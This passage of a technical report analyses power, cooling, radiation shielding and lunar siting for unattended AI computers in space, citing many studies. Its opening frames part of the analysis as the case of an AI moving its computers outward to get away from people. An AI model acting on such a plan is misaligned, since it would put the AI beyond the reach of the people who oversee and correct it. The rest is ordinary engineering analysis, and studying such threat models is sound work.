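These areas are slightly too large because cold cells convert light somewhat more efficiently. The arrays on NASA's Juno probe had a similar drop in output. They could deliver about 14 kW near the Earth but only about 500 watts on arrival at Jupiter. An AI that moved its computers outwards to get away from people would need a larger area of solar panels to supply the same power.

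### How a reactor makes electricity

A fission reactor produces heat at the same rate wherever it is, and a converter turns part of that heat into electricity. If the electrical output is *P* and the converted share is η, the waste heat is *P* × (1/η − 1). At 25 per cent, a reasonable figure for a gas turbine or a Stirling engine, 1.25 MW of electricity requires 5 MW of heat, of which 3.75 MW is waste. Thermoelectric converters have no moving parts but convert only a few per cent of the heat. At 5 per cent, the same electrical output would leave almost 24 MW of waste heat.

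This heat needs a separate radiator, which can run much hotter than the computers' radiator because it doesn't have to keep chips cool. At 500 K (227°C), Turyshev's radiator formula gives an area of about 1,460 square metres for the turbine's waste heat, less than half the 3,260 square metres that the computers need at 60°C. The thermoelectric version would need about 9,300 square metres.

Raising the radiator's temperature further allows it to be smaller but makes the engine less efficient, because the temperature difference across the engine shrinks. An ideal engine needs the least radiator area when its cold side is at three quarters of the absolute temperature of its hot side, which gives an efficiency of 25 per cent. Real engines reach perhaps half of the ideal efficiency, so designers usually accept a larger, cooler radiator to avoid a bigger reactor.

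Fuel is hardly a constraint. Fission of one gram of uranium-235 yields about a megawatt-day of heat, so the 5 MW reactor would split roughly 20 kg in ten years. The machinery around the core is more likely to fail. A closed Brayton system, in which the same gas circulates through a turbine and compressor, depends on gas-tight seals and a rotor that spins tens of thousands of times a minute. Stirling engines, which use pistons, can be durable. By 2020, one small unit at NASA's Glenn Research Center had run for 14 years without maintenance. Nobody has shown that a complete system, including the reactor, can run for a comparable time.

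Reactors emit neutrons and gamma rays that would damage AI accelerators. Designers put a shield between the core and the electronics and separate them with a long boom. The core stays radioactive after it shuts down, so a repair robot would need radiation-hardened electronics to work near it.

### What reactors have done in space

SNAP-10A, launched in April 1965, is still the only American reactor to have reached orbit, according to Aviation Week's *Space Nuclear Ambitions Face A Defining Test*. It weighed about 435 kg, used thermoelectric converters, and supplied a little over 500 watts. After 43 days, an electrical fault elsewhere in the satellite shut the reactor down permanently.

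The Soviet Union flew dozens of reactors, often on spy satellites (MIT Technology Review, in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Most supplied about 3 kW to ocean-surveillance radars and ran for weeks or a few months. One of the satellites, Kosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Two test satellites launched in 1987 carried a more advanced type of reactor called TOPAZ, and the longer-lived one ran for about eleven months. No fission reactor is known to have worked in orbit for much longer than that. The isotope generators on the Voyager probes have run since 1977, but they use radioactive decay instead of fission and supplied each probe with less than half a kilowatt even when new.

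The best recent test of a space reactor took place on the ground in Nevada in March 2018, when NASA and the Department of Energy ran KRUSTY, a prototype for a 1 kW reactor, for 28 hours. Pipes filled with sodium carried heat from a uranium core at about 800°C to two Stirling engines and to simulators that stood in for the other engines. When the team cut the cooling, the core warmed and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the fission rate fell without any command. This self-regulation is valuable in an unattended reactor, but a 28-hour test provides almost no evidence about wear over ten years.

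As of 2026, NASA is developing two 20 kW reactors. The Space Reactor-1 Freedom spacecraft is due to leave for Mars in late 2028. EconoTimes' *NASA Taps Sierra Lobo for Power System on Nuclear Mars Mission* reports that Sierra Lobo will supply its closed Brayton equipment, while Idaho National Laboratory develops the reactor. An October review settled on a shorter boom, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory won a $39.3 million contract for the cooling, according to Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026). Controllers would start the reactor only after the craft has escaped Earth, according to Brown's *NASA plans to send a working nuclear reactor toward Mars* (2026).

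The other, Lunar Reactor-1, would power a Moon base through the two-week lunar night. On 23 November, NASA asked companies for proposals, due by 21 December, and it wants the reactor ready for launch by 2030, according to Jspace News' *NASA seeks industry partners for a Moon nuclear reactor* (2026). The reactor must last at least five years. There is some reason to doubt the schedule, because the United States has started and cancelled several nuclear propulsion programmes over the past 75 years. The latest, DRACO, ended in 2025 because of its cost and the difficulty of testing safely on the ground.

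Either reactor would supply little power by AI standards. If overhead adds a quarter to the power the computers use, 20 kW can support 16 kW of computing, enough for eight of the 72 GPUs in the system that NVIDIA is adapting for SpaceX.

### Which supply lasts longest, and at what mass

| Supply | Mass per kW of computing power | Longest relevant record |
|---|---|---|
| Triple-junction array, dawn-dusk orbit, sized for 10 years | 15 kg | 8 years with a 1.4% loss |
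| Silicon array losing 8% a year, dawn-dusk orbit, sized for 10 years | 33 kg | More than 20 years, for better-protected cells |
| The same silicon in a shaded orbit, with batteries drained to 30% depth | 67 kg | About 19 years, for batteries drained much less |
| Reactor at 150 kg per kW of electricity | 190 kg | About 11 months |

The reactor's mass is based on NASA's 2022 goal of a 40 kW lunar unit weighing no more than six tonnes. Space Reactor-1 Freedom weighs 600 kg per kW of electricity, but that includes its thrusters and three Mars helicopters. Larger reactors should weigh less per kW because the core and shield grow more slowly than the output, though nobody has built a megawatt reactor for space.

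Near the Earth, a well-protected solar array in a dawn-dusk orbit is the lightest supply and has the best record. Even cheap silicon, oversized to offset losses of 8 per cent a year for twenty years, would weigh less than half as much as the reactor. A reactor of 190 kg per kW of computing power becomes lighter than Turyshev's array only beyond about 3.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, in the outer asteroid belt. In places with long nights, a reactor can be lighter much closer to the Sun, because it also replaces the batteries.

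Impacts will destroy some of the cells, but most will probably outlast the equipment that keeps them pointed at the Sun. Forethought attributes about a fifth of all spacecraft failures to attitude control, most often to reaction wheels, the motor-driven wheels that turn a satellite. A flat panel with cells on one face collects on average only a quarter of its full power if it tumbles at random, so a satellite that can't control its pointing loses most of its computing even if its cells still work.

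## Radiation by location and what shielding achieves

Even a thin metal box stops the slow protons that wear out solar cells, so the chips inside get their radiation dose from faster particles. The number of faster particles depends mostly on the orbit, and shielding helps far more in some orbits than in others.

### Where the particles come from

The Earth's magnetic field traps protons and electrons in two belts. *Coalescence of Designed and Natural Space Radiological Environments* (Steiner, Caffrey and Barth, 2025) puts the inner belt, which is rich in fast protons, at altitudes of about 1,000 to 12,000 km. The outer belt, at 13,000 to 60,000 km, consists mainly of fast electrons. Most low orbits pass beneath the inner belt, except over South America and the South Atlantic, where it dips towards the ground. According to *Mission Radiation Environment Modeling and Analysis* (Alena, 2022),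 a satellite at 500 km in an orbit tilted like the space station's crosses this region on 9 of its 15 daily orbits. The proton flux there rises from about 30 per square centimetre per second to more than 200,000.

Solar particle storms come from flares and eruptions of plasma. They deliver protons with energies of tens to hundreds of MeV (millions of electronvolts) over hours or days. Alena counts about four large storms a year on average, but most fall in the active part of the Sun's 11-year cycle. Earth's magnetic field deflects these protons away from low orbits near the equator, but many reach the polar regions, which a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit crosses on every orbit.

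Galactic cosmic rays are atomic nuclei from outside the solar system, often with energies of thousands of MeV. They arrive steadily, in somewhat larger numbers when the Sun is quiet, and matter more for sudden faults than for total dose. Steiner and colleagues put the dose from cosmic rays at only about 10 rad a year in lightly shielded silicon. But about one in a hundred of the nuclei is heavier than helium, and a single heavy nucleus leaves a dense trail of charge that can cause latch-up.

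### The models and their errors

For decades engineers estimated radiation in the belts with two NASA models, AE8 for electrons and AP8 for protons. The Air Force Research Laboratory released their successors, AE9 and AP9, in 2012, and the combined package is now called IRENE. The laboratory's *AE9/AP9/SPM-IRENE Radiation Environment Model* (2017) describes maps built from 45 sets of satellite measurements, with estimates of their uncertainty. Separate statistical models cover solar storms and cosmic rays.

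A second program, usually SHIELDOSE-2, then calculates the dose from these particles. It gives the dose absorbed by a speck of silicon at the centre of an aluminium sphere. According to *An Assessment of the Space Radiation Environment* (2015), the program assumes that protons travel in straight lines. Real satellites are thicker on some sides than others, so two chips in the same box can receive quite different doses.

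NASA's *Cross-Program Design Specification for Natural Environments (DSNE)* (2020) tells designers who use the older AE8 and AP8 models to double the results. *A Comparison of Trapped Particle Models in Low Earth Orbit* (2021) found that the newer AE9 and AP9 generally give higher fluxes than AE8 and AP8 at 500 to 600 km. The newer models are not always more accurate, however. *Empirical radiation belt models* found that AP8 matched the Jason-2 satellite's proton measurements better than AP9 did.

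Higher up, the models' errors are larger. In *Determining Ionizing Doses in Medium Earth Orbits Using Long-Term GPS Particle Measurements*, Chen, Carver and colleagues (2020) calculated doses from detectors on a GPS satellite at 20,200 km. Behind 2.54 mm of aluminium, the electron dose averaged 237 krad a year over one solar cycle, compared with 177 krad from the AE8 model and 136 krad from AE9. The annual dose ranged from 4 krad in 2009 to 542 krad in 2017. In geostationary orbit, the same team found measured doses well below the models' averages, so no single correction factor works for every orbit.

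### Yearly dose by orbit

The 10 mm column below comes from Forethought and the 5 mm column from Alena. The last column comes from Steiner and colleagues, except for the two averages, which Chen and colleagues calculated from electron measurements.

| Location | Rad a year behind 10 mm of aluminium | Behind 5 mm | Behind 2.54 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 50 | – | – |
| 500 km, polar | – | 333 | – |
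| 550 km | 150 | – | 2,470 |
| 800 km | 1,000 to 2,000 | – | 5,570 |
| Medium orbit, 20,200 km (GPS) | – | – | 237,000 (average) |
| Medium orbit, 300 to 30,000 km | – | – | 1,195,000 |
| Geostationary, about 36,000 km | – | 5,930 | 17,300 (average); 259,000 (bad year) |
| Interplanetary space | – | 2,150 | about 4,300 |

Steiner and colleagues calculated doses for a bad year, with the Sun at its most active and a 95 per cent confidence level, which explains part of the fifteenfold gap in geostationary orbit. Their interplanetary dose is double their figure for the Moon's surface, where the ground blocks half the sky. Nearly all of the interplanetary dose comes from solar storms, so in a quiet year a spacecraft between the planets might receive little more than the 10 rad from cosmic rays.

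Forethought's three figures for low orbits probably derive from one estimate. Its figure of 150 rad at 550 km comes from Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), which calculates the dose for a sun-synchronous orbit but places its example satellites at 650 km. The other two figures are consistent with Forethought's rule of thumb that the proton flux changes tenfold for every 300 km of altitude. Starting from 150 rad at 550 km, the rule gives 47 rad at 400 km and about 1,000 rad at 800 km. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes the 150 rad as a proton-beam observation by Google, but Google used the beam to test the chip and calculated the dose with a model.

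Alena's work provides an independent check. He estimates a dose of 333 rad a year for a polar orbit at 500 km, made up of 208 from the belts, 120 from solar storms and 5 from cosmic rays. Under Forethought's rule, the belt dose rises to about 305 rad at 550 km. Alena also finds that going from 5 to 20 mm of aluminium only halves the dose, so going from 5 to 10 mm should remove about 30 per cent. The total at 550 km behind 10 mm is then roughly 300 rad a year, or 220 without solar storms. Alena probably overstates the solar storm dose, because he adds the same 120 rad to an equatorial orbit, which solar particles hardly reach.

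Forethought's figure of 150 rad a year is the right order of magnitude but may be too low by up to a factor of two. The difference hardly matters for a five-year mission. Over ten years, however, 220 to 300 rad a year adds up to 2,200 to 3,000 rad, more than the 2,000 rad at which the memory of Google's test chip first showed irregularities.

At 400 km, NASA's proton table for the space station's orbit, combined with standard figures for how much energy protons lose in metal, implies about 180 rad a year behind 10 mm of metal. The table is meant for design and errs on the high side. Dosimeters inside the station, behind thicker walls, record roughly 10 rad a year. Forethought's estimate of 50 rad looks reasonable because it lies between these two figures. Its range for 800 km is harder to confirm. The 5,570 rad behind a quarter as much metal is compatible with that range, but much of that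 dose comes from electrons that 10 mm would stop.

SpaceX's approved orbits reach up to 1,002 km. If the rule of thumb holds at that altitude, a satellite there would absorb almost 5,000 rad a year behind 10 mm of shielding, about thirty times the dose at 550 km.

### Why the second centimetre helps less

A charged particle loses energy by pulling electrons off the atoms it passes, and it stops when its energy runs out. To get through 2.54 mm of aluminium, an electron needs about 1 MeV and a proton about 20 MeV. To get through 10 mm, an electron needs about 5.5 MeV and a proton about 48 MeV. A proton needs about 71 MeV to get through 20 mm.

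NASA's tables for the space station's orbit list 27 billion electrons and 166 million protons per square centimetre per day. Fewer than one in 200,000 of the electrons has more than 5 MeV, so 10 mm of aluminium stops practically all of them. It also stops 98 per cent of the protons. A second 10 mm stops only about a fifth of the remaining protons and lowers the dose from about 180 rad a year to about 130. The first layer stops the slow particles, and most of the fast ones that remain pass through the second, an effect Alena calls beam hardening.

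Cosmic rays are faster still. A 1,000 MeV proton could cross about 1.5 metres of aluminium before it ran out of energy, but it would probably hit an atomic nucleus first and break it up. The fragments include neutrons, which pass easily through more metal because they carry no charge. Electrons also produce secondary radiation, X-rays, when they stop. ECSS, the European standards body for space engineering, lists secondary neutrons as a possible cause of single-event effects behind heavy shielding in low orbit, but says they are not usually a concern for commercial missions. On Mars, where cosmic rays supply most of the dose, Steiner and colleagues expect added aluminium to increase it. A thick shield can therefore lower the total dose while doing little or nothing to prevent single-event effects.

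### The mass of a shell

Turyshev's overheating example, a 25 kg module that draws 5 kW, also serves to estimate the mass of a shield. If it measures 60 by 40 by 10 cm, a closed shell around it has these masses:

| Stops protons up to | Aluminium | Polyethylene | Water, without its tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 MeV | 20 kg (10 mm thick) | 15 kg (21 mm) | 16 kg (21 mm) |
| 71 MeV | 42 kg (20 mm thick) | 34 kg (41 mm) | 37 kg (42 mm) |

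Polyethylene and water need less mass for the same shielding because they contain a lot of hydrogen, which has more electrons per gram than any other element. Hydrogen nuclei cannot break up into fragments, and they slow neutrons well. The mass advantage shrinks as the shielding gets thicker, because a bulkier layer has a larger outer surface. Polyethylene traps heat and softens when hot, while water can leak or freeze. Aluminium conducts heat and can double as the module's frame, so the choice is often between aluminium alone and aluminium with a plastic lining. Alena also suggests tantalum foil on the most sensitive chips.

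The thinner aluminium shell adds 4 kg per kW of computing power and the thicker one adds 8 kg, compared with 34 to 59 kg per kW for Turyshev's whole system. The second centimetre of aluminium more than doubles the shell's mass but cuts the radiation dose by less than a third, so a lower orbit is usually a better way to reduce the dose.

Enclosing many modules in a single vault takes less metal per module than shielding each one separately. Forethought estimates that a 20 mm shell for a satellite would cost $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram. That implies a 400 kg shell, enough to enclose a cube about 1.1 metres on a side. Forethought estimates that the chips inside would cost $9 million. *A Space Weather Information Service Based Upon Remote and In-Situ Measurements* (2015), a plan for spacecraft that would watch solar eruptions from closer to the Sun, specifies 9 mm of aluminium, or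 43 kg per spacecraft, to protect against nine years of radiation.

### An extreme solar storm

The severe solar storm in NASA's specification would add about 15 rad from protons behind 10 mm of aluminium in the space station's orbit. That is roughly five weeks of the normal dose at 550 km, using Forethought's yearly figure. Alena's allowance is 30 rad per storm. A dawn-dusk satellite would receive more because it crosses the poles, but even ten times the 15 rad would only equal about a year's normal dose. A storm is therefore unlikely to destroy well-shielded chips in low orbit through dose alone.

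Farther from Earth, the magnetic field gives less protection. Chen and colleagues report that a storm in September 2017 produced a peak of 220 rad in a day in GPS orbit and more than 10 krad in geostationary orbit, both behind 2.54 mm of shielding. The geostationary figure may be too high, because Steiner and colleagues' work implies only 4.3 krad for a whole bad year in open space.

Errors would rise much more sharply than the dose. Google's tests suggest about one undetected wrong result per chip for every 17 rad. At 150 rad a year, a thousand chips would produce about 24 such errors a day. If the 15 rad arrived over two days, they would produce about 440 a day, and roughly 7 per cent of the host computers would crash and need a restart. Operators could pause the work and reload the models afterwards, but unattended machines would have to do this themselves while the computers in charge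 of recovery were also crashing.

*Last Year's Monster Solar Storm* (Lee, 2026) reports that a flare on 11 November 2025 caused the largest rise in ground-level radiation in almost 20 years. Forethought expects a storm like the Carrington event of 1859, the most powerful on record, every 150 to 500 years, or a chance of about 2 to 6 per cent per decade.

Solar eruptions also heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases the drag on satellites. In February 2022 this brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, according to Forethought, or 40 according to Space Daily's *In February 2022, a geomagnetic storm* (2026), which rates the storm as minor. The satellites were at only 210 km. At their working altitude of 550 km, the air is much thinner and thrusters could make up for the extra drag.

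In a dawn-dusk orbit, an array that faces the Sun already flies edge-on to the thin air. Drag becomes a danger if the storm also disables the satellite's pointing. A tumbling satellite with Turyshev's ratio of array area to mass would lose about 300 metres of altitude a day at 550 km when the Sun is active, and about a kilometre a day while a storm tripled the air's density. The storm would pass in a few days, but the satellite would keep sinking, and would sink faster as it reached denser air. Unless it regained control of its pointing, it would probably burn up within about a year, long before radiation wore out its chips.

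### From particles to a particular chip

The models give the number and energy of the particles that reach a piece of silicon, but they cannot predict how a given accelerator will respond when hit. That depends on the size and layout of its transistors, the memory beside it and how its circuits handle a surge of current. To predict an error rate, engineers must first test the chip in a particle beam to measure how much energy a particle must deposit to upset it. Alena warns that a small difference in this threshold can greatly change the predicted rate.

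*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that vulnerability to radiation depends on the whole stack of hardware and software, because the same flipped bit might have no effect on a calculation's result, corrupt a model's weights or crash the operating system. Two satellites with identical shielding in the same orbit could therefore have very different failure records.

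## Studies of the Moon as a site for unattended computers

A computer on the Moon could sit under several metres of rock, far more shielding than any rocket could carry. Since 2009, NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon's ground temperature with its Diviner instrument and measured radiation with another, CRaTER. Researchers can use these data, along with data from a few landers, to compare four kinds of site: the open surface, polar ridges with sunlight nearly all year, polar craters that sunlight never reaches, and pits that may open into caves.

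### Temperature and sunlight

Near the Moon's equator, the ground reaches 387 to 397 K (about 120°C) at noon and cools to about 95 K (−178°C) just before sunrise, according to the UCLA-led Diviner team (UCLA, 2018). Day and night each last almost 15 Earth days.

At the poles, the Sun circles close to the horizon. A few ridges near the south pole are high enough to be sunlit for 80 to 90 per cent of the year, with dark spells of several days in winter. The ground there stays at roughly 220 K. Some crater floors nearby get no direct sunlight, and Diviner has recorded less than 30 K in places. Heat calculations are less certain for such craters than elsewhere. Martinez and Siegler (2021) point out in *A Global Thermal Conductivity Model for Lunar Regolith at Low Temperatures* that standard models do not match the infrared data from the coldest polar ground.

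A computer in a dark crater would need power from a reactor, a cable from a sunlit rim, or a laser aimed at it from space. *Phased-Array Laser Power Beaming from Cislunar Space to the Lunar Surface* (2025) gives an example in which the receiver converts 55 per cent of the laser light into electricity. Such a receiver would produce 102 kW of waste heat while supplying 125 kW of electricity (100 kW for computing and 25 kW for overhead). Removing that heat would take about 130 square metres of radiator at 350 K, in addition to the radiators for the computers.

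Lunar pits form where the roof of an old lava tube collapses. Scientists know of more than 200, according to Eos' *Lunar lava tube revealed beneath collapsed pit*. In *Thermal and Illumination Environments of Lunar Pits and Caves*, Horvath, Hayne and Paige (2022) found two pits about 100 K warmer at night than the ground around them. They calculate that a pit floor near the equator can exceed 420 K by day, while a cave that sunlight doesn't reach would stay at about 290 K, or 17°C.

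The best evidence for such a cave is indirect. Carrer and colleagues (2024), in *Radar evidence of an accessible cave conduit on the Moon*, reanalysed 2010 radar images of the Mare Tranquillitatis pit and attributed part of the echo to a passage tens of metres long. No machine has been inside. *Lava Tube Exploration with LunarLeaper* (2026) describes a mission that would explore a lava tube.

### How much radiation reaches the ground

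China's Chang'e-4 lander, which reached the far side of the Moon in January 2019, carries a dosimeter. *First measurements of the radiation dose on the lunar surface* (Zhang, Wimmer-Schweingruber and colleagues, 2020) reports that it measured 13.2 millionths of a gray per hour in silicon, behind the equivalent of about 3.5 mm of aluminium. That is about 12 rad a year, compared with Forethought's figure of 150 rad a year behind thicker metal in orbit at 550 km. The lunar dose is lower because the Moon has no radiation belts. Neutral particles, mainly neutrons that cosmic rays knock out of the soil, supplied about a quarter of the lunar dose. When CRaTER passed overhead, its reading for charged particles agreed with the lander's to within 2 per cent.

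The lander's measurements did not include a solar storm, but CRaTER's longer record does. Mazur, Zeitlin and colleagues (2015) report in *Update on Radiation Dose From Galactic and Solar Protons at the Moon* that CRaTER measured about 70 rad in five and a half years behind the equivalent of 16 mm of aluminium. The strongest storm in that period added only about 10 rad, but they estimate that a storm like the one in August 1972 would have added several thousand. That could exceed the 2,000 rad at which the memory of Google's test chip first showed irregularities. The ordinary dose is already very low, so the reasons to bury a computer are rare storms and single-event effects.

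Moving to another site on the Moon's surface would do little to reduce the radiation dose. In modelling presented to a National Academies (2025) panel, doses from a severe solar storm differed by less than 10 per cent across 13 candidate landing regions near the south pole. The rim of Shackleton crater was more exposed than other places.

A wall thickness that suits people might be a poor choice for computers. According to the Associated Press (2020), German researchers recommend soil walls 80 cm thick for astronauts, because thicker ones would give off secondary radiation. But Zhang and colleagues cite an Apollo 17 experiment in which the number of slow neutrons, which can flip bits in chips that contain boron-10, increased with depth until about 150 grams of soil per square centimetre, or roughly 80 cm. A few more metres of soil would solve the problem. *Lowest-radiation environments in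 the Solar System* (2024) calculates that 5 metres of rock leaves only 0.005 per cent of the incoming protons, and cites estimates that the roofs of lava tubes are 45 to 90 metres thick.

The Moon has no air to burn up small meteoroids, so they hit every exposed site at full speed, although the ground blocks those that would come from below. The Associated Press (2024) lists protection from meteoroids among the advantages of a cave, but adds that the cave's walls might need reinforcement.

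| Site | Temperature | Sunlight | Radiation | Small impacts | View of cold sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open surface near the equator | 95 to 397 K | Half the time | About 12 rad a year, plus storms | From half the sky | Good overhead, hot ground at the sides |
| Polar ridge | Roughly 220 K | 80 to 90% of the year | Similar | Similar | Good overhead |
| Dark polar crater | Below 150 K, in places below 30 K | None | Slightly less | Slightly fewer | Good; the walls are cold too |
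| Pit floor near the equator | Above 420 K at its hottest | Only when the Sun is high | Less | Fewer | Narrow |
| Cave | About 290 K | None | Almost none | Almost none | None |

### Why the ground cannot cool a computer

Lunar soil is a loose powder in a vacuum, so heat passes mainly where the grains touch. *Global Regolith Thermophysical Properties of the Moon* (Hayne, Bandfield and colleagues, 2017) used Diviner data to calculate a thermal conductivity of 0.00074 watts per metre per degree at the surface and 0.0034 about a metre down. India's Chandrayaan-3 lander pushed a probe into the ground and measured about 0.012 at a depth of 8 cm, according to *Lunar Dust* (2025). This higher value is still less than half the conductivity of polystyrene foam.

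A buried plate at 60°C, in soil that is 83 degrees cooler a metre away, would lose 0.0034 × 83 = 0.28 watts per square metre. To shed 125 kW, it would have to cover about 440,000 square metres, or some 60 football pitches. With the Indian figure, it would still need about 125,000 square metres. A radiator at the same temperature with a clear view of the sky needs about 200 square metres.

The radiator has to lie flat. At 60°C it emits about 630 watts per square metre, and with new white paint it would absorb about 120 watts per square metre from the noon sun at the equator. An upright panel there would absorb nearly 600 watts per square metre from the hot ground, leaving almost no capacity to cool the equipment. The far-side radio observatory designed in the *NASA Probe Study Report* (2019) therefore has its main radiator facing straight up. An ordinary radiator would go on cooling the equipment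 at night until it froze, so the observatory uses heat pipes that carry less heat then. *Variable Emissivity Modeling for Sustainable Lunar Surface Habitats* (2026) models another way to limit cooling at night, a surface whose emissivity can drop from 0.8 to 0.2, which cuts heat loss by three quarters at a given temperature.

A radiator in a cave faces rock instead of sky. The rock is cooler than the panel at first, but it absorbs less heat as it warms. Solid basalt conducts heat several hundred times better than soil, but walls at 60°C would still absorb only about 8 watts per square metre after a year and 2.5 after ten. Shedding 125 kW would therefore take about 16,000 square metres of wall after a year and 50,000 after ten, probably more than a passage tens of metres long contains. The radiator therefore has to stay on the surface, connected to the computers by a coolant loop that runs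 up the pit and carries about 3 kg of water a second. A leak in that loop could stop every computer in the cave.

### Power through a 354-hour night

Away from the poles, a solar-powered computer has to store enough energy for a night of 354 hours:

- 125 kW × 354 h = 44,250 kWh
- 44,250 kWh / (0.2 kWh per kg × 0.8 × 0.8) = about 346,000 kg

The two factors of 0.8 are the share of the charge used each night and the capacity left in an aged battery. With Turyshev's ranges for lithium-ion cells, the battery would weigh 230 to 530 tonnes. Turyshev allows 50 to 75 kg per kW for an orbital cluster including its service robots, or 5 to 7.5 tonnes for 100 kW. The lunar battery alone would weigh at least 30 times as much. The solar array must also be about twice as large, because it has to run the computers and charge the battery at the same time. Wear is less of a problem than in orbit, since the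 battery goes through only about 12 cycles a year.

Hydrogen fuel cells store more energy per kilogram than batteries. They could supply 125 kW through the lunar night from about 22 tonnes of hydrogen and oxygen, not counting the tanks. An electrolyser would split the water they produce back into hydrogen and oxygen by day, but this system adds pumps, valves and seals that can fail. *Ensuring Uninterrupted Power Supply to Lunar Installations Through an Organic Rankine Cycle* (2019) proposes an engine that would draw heat from soil a few metres down at night and release its waste heat through a radiator. To deliver 125 kW, even an ideal engine working between 250 K and 190 K would need about 520 kW of heat. Lunar soil conducts heat poorly, so it would supply this heat as slowly as it absorbs heat from a computer.

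A reactor for 100 kW of computing would weigh about 19 tonnes, at the 190 kg per kW estimated earlier. That is the lightest way to compute all night, if a reactor can run for years without repair. On a polar ridge with a four-day dark spell, the battery would shrink to about 94 tonnes, which is still far too heavy. A solar-powered site could instead shut down in the dark and use a little stored energy to keep its parts warm. At 1 kW of heating, an equatorial site would need less than 3 tonnes of batteries, but it would lose half its computing time, and its parts would heat up and cool down every month.

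### Dust on radiators, seals and joints

Lunar dust consists of sharp fragments that wind and water have never worn smooth. Sunlight and the solar wind charge them, so they cling to surfaces. Rocket exhaust throws them long distances, and wheels and digging tools stir up more.

The dust is dark, so covering a fifth of a white radiator with it would raise the share of sunlight the panel absorbs from 9 to about 25 per cent. At noon on the equator, this would reduce the heat shed by a panel at 60°C from 505 to about 285 watts per square metre. A continuous layer of dust also insulates the panel. At Hayne's surface conductivity, 500 watts per square metre would need a temperature difference of nearly 70 degrees to pass through a tenth of a millimetre of dust. Darkening affects a flat radiator at a pole less because little sunlight falls on it, but insulation affects it just as much.

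Lunar dust makes seals leak and grinds the bearing surfaces in joints. During the Apollo missions, it kept some sample containers from sealing and wore away the astronauts' suits within days. A robot that swaps computer modules would have to protect every coolant and electrical connector it opened from the dust. In March 2025, NASA tested a partial remedy on Firefly's Blue Ghost lander, using electrodes in a surface to throw the dust off. The system has no moving parts, but the lander worked for only about two weeks, too short a time to test whether the system would last for years.

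### Machines that survived the night

The machines that have operated longest on the Moon had nuclear heat or power. The instrument station that Apollo 12 left in November 1969 ran on a radioisotope generator for almost eight years, until NASA switched it off in 1977. China's Chang'e-3 lander touched down in December 2013 and was reportedly still working in 2020. Its rover became unable to drive during its second lunar day.

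Chang'e-4 carries a radioisotope generator and three radioisotope heaters. It hibernates at night and closes a lid over its dosimeter. The lander and its rover were both still working in September 2020, according to Space.com's *We now know exactly how much radiation astronauts will face*. They had been through about 21 lunar nights by then. The heat sources add radiation, so Zhang and colleagues had to subtract 5.2 millionths of a gray per hour from their measurements, equal to 40 per cent of the natural dose.

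Japan's SLIM lander had no such heaters, and its builders did not design it to survive the cold, yet it resumed operating after three lunar nights in 2024. These machines show that electronics can withstand years of monthly day-night cycles if something keeps them warm, but none of them ran an AI accelerator or pumped 100 kW of heat to a radiator.

### Designs and first payloads

IBM researchers published an early design in 2024, *Designing (Not Only) Lunar Space Data Centers*. IBM's *One giant leap for AI* describes the design as a tiered system in which rovers and small satellites, which have little power to spare, pass the data they collect to larger shared computers. Those computers filter and compress the data before sending results to Earth. Martin Schmatz, one of the researchers, also says that any machine that must run for decades needs a secure update system that can replace itself,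 because the algorithms that verify software updates will eventually become vulnerable.

A later study for the European Space Agency, by Weiss, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) in *Deep Tech to Space*, quantitatively models a small lunar version, in which a computer on a lander serves 20 rovers in 2040. It compares this design with two satellite designs for 2032.

| | Lunar lander | Satellite designs |
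|---|---|---|
| Total power | 300 W | 500 W and 2,000 W |
| Mass per kW | 227 kg | About 32 kg |
| Cost of power per watt | €21,606 | €97 to €99 |

The rovers would need only 0.3 trillion operations per second, and the lander would provide 14.5 trillion. The forecast of computing performance looks too cautious, because an NVIDIA H100 already delivers more operations per second per watt than forecast at standard 32-bit precision. There is no past lunar computer to check the model against, but a more than 200-fold difference in the cost of power is large enough to matter anyway.

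Lonestar, an American startup, has sent two small payloads to the Moon. Communications of the ACM reports that the first flew on a Nova-C lander in February 2024 and that Lonestar's systems use Linux and off-the-shelf servers and chips. The lander tipped over and did not restart after its first lunar night. The second payload, a data store measuring 26 by 17 cm, launched on 26 February 2025, according to *Freedom Data Center*, a page by BIG, the architects who designed its case. Its lander also ended up on its side and ran out of power within about a day. Neither payload provides evidence about how long computers last on the surface.

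Leong (2026) reports in *NASA And HPE Are Launching An AI Supercomputer Straight To The Moon* that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) is preparing a more capable machine. HPE plans to run AI and the first high-performance computing benchmarks on the lunar surface with its Spaceborne Computer-4, aboard a rover built by Astrolab. The computer has a GPU and no fan, according to Tom's Hardware's *HPE says it will run the first supercomputer benchmarks on the Moon*. It is due to reach Mons Mouton, near the south pole, in late 2026, according to ServerNews' *На Луне вот-вот появится почти обычный суперкомпьютер на колёсах* (2026). Boyle (2026) reports in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* that Starcloud plans to send a prototype to lunar orbit instead, on a Firefly spacecraft in 2028.

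### What burial is worth

Rock would protect the chips from solar storms, most single-event effects and the monthly temperature swings. The radiator, the antenna and any solar array must stay outside, where they would still be exposed to dust and meteoroids. Rock also would not prevent pump wear, converter failures or software faults.

Surrounding a box 2 metres wide with 2 metres of soil takes about 110 tonnes. Surrounding it with 7 metres, roughly equivalent to 5 metres of rock, takes about 2,000 tonnes. The soil is already on the Moon, but the digging machine has to land there and keep working in the dust it raises. A natural cave avoids the digging but requires robots that can climb in and out of a deep pit with spare parts.

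Everything else has to come from Earth, and landing it is expensive. Getting from low Earth orbit to the lunar surface requires a change in speed of about 6 km per second. With methane engines, that means at least 5 tonnes in low orbit for every tonne landed, and the landed mass includes the lander itself. NASA's plan to return astronauts to the surface depends on 15 Starship launches, according to *NASA's Moon Plan Depends on 15 Starship Launches. There's Just One Problem* (Lapointe, 2026). One hypothesis in *Six Hypotheses for Accelerating the Lunar Economy* (2024) is that a shared heating and cooling station could remove up to 60 per cent of the mass of each system that used it. Such a station would also expose every computer connected to it to a common-cause failure.

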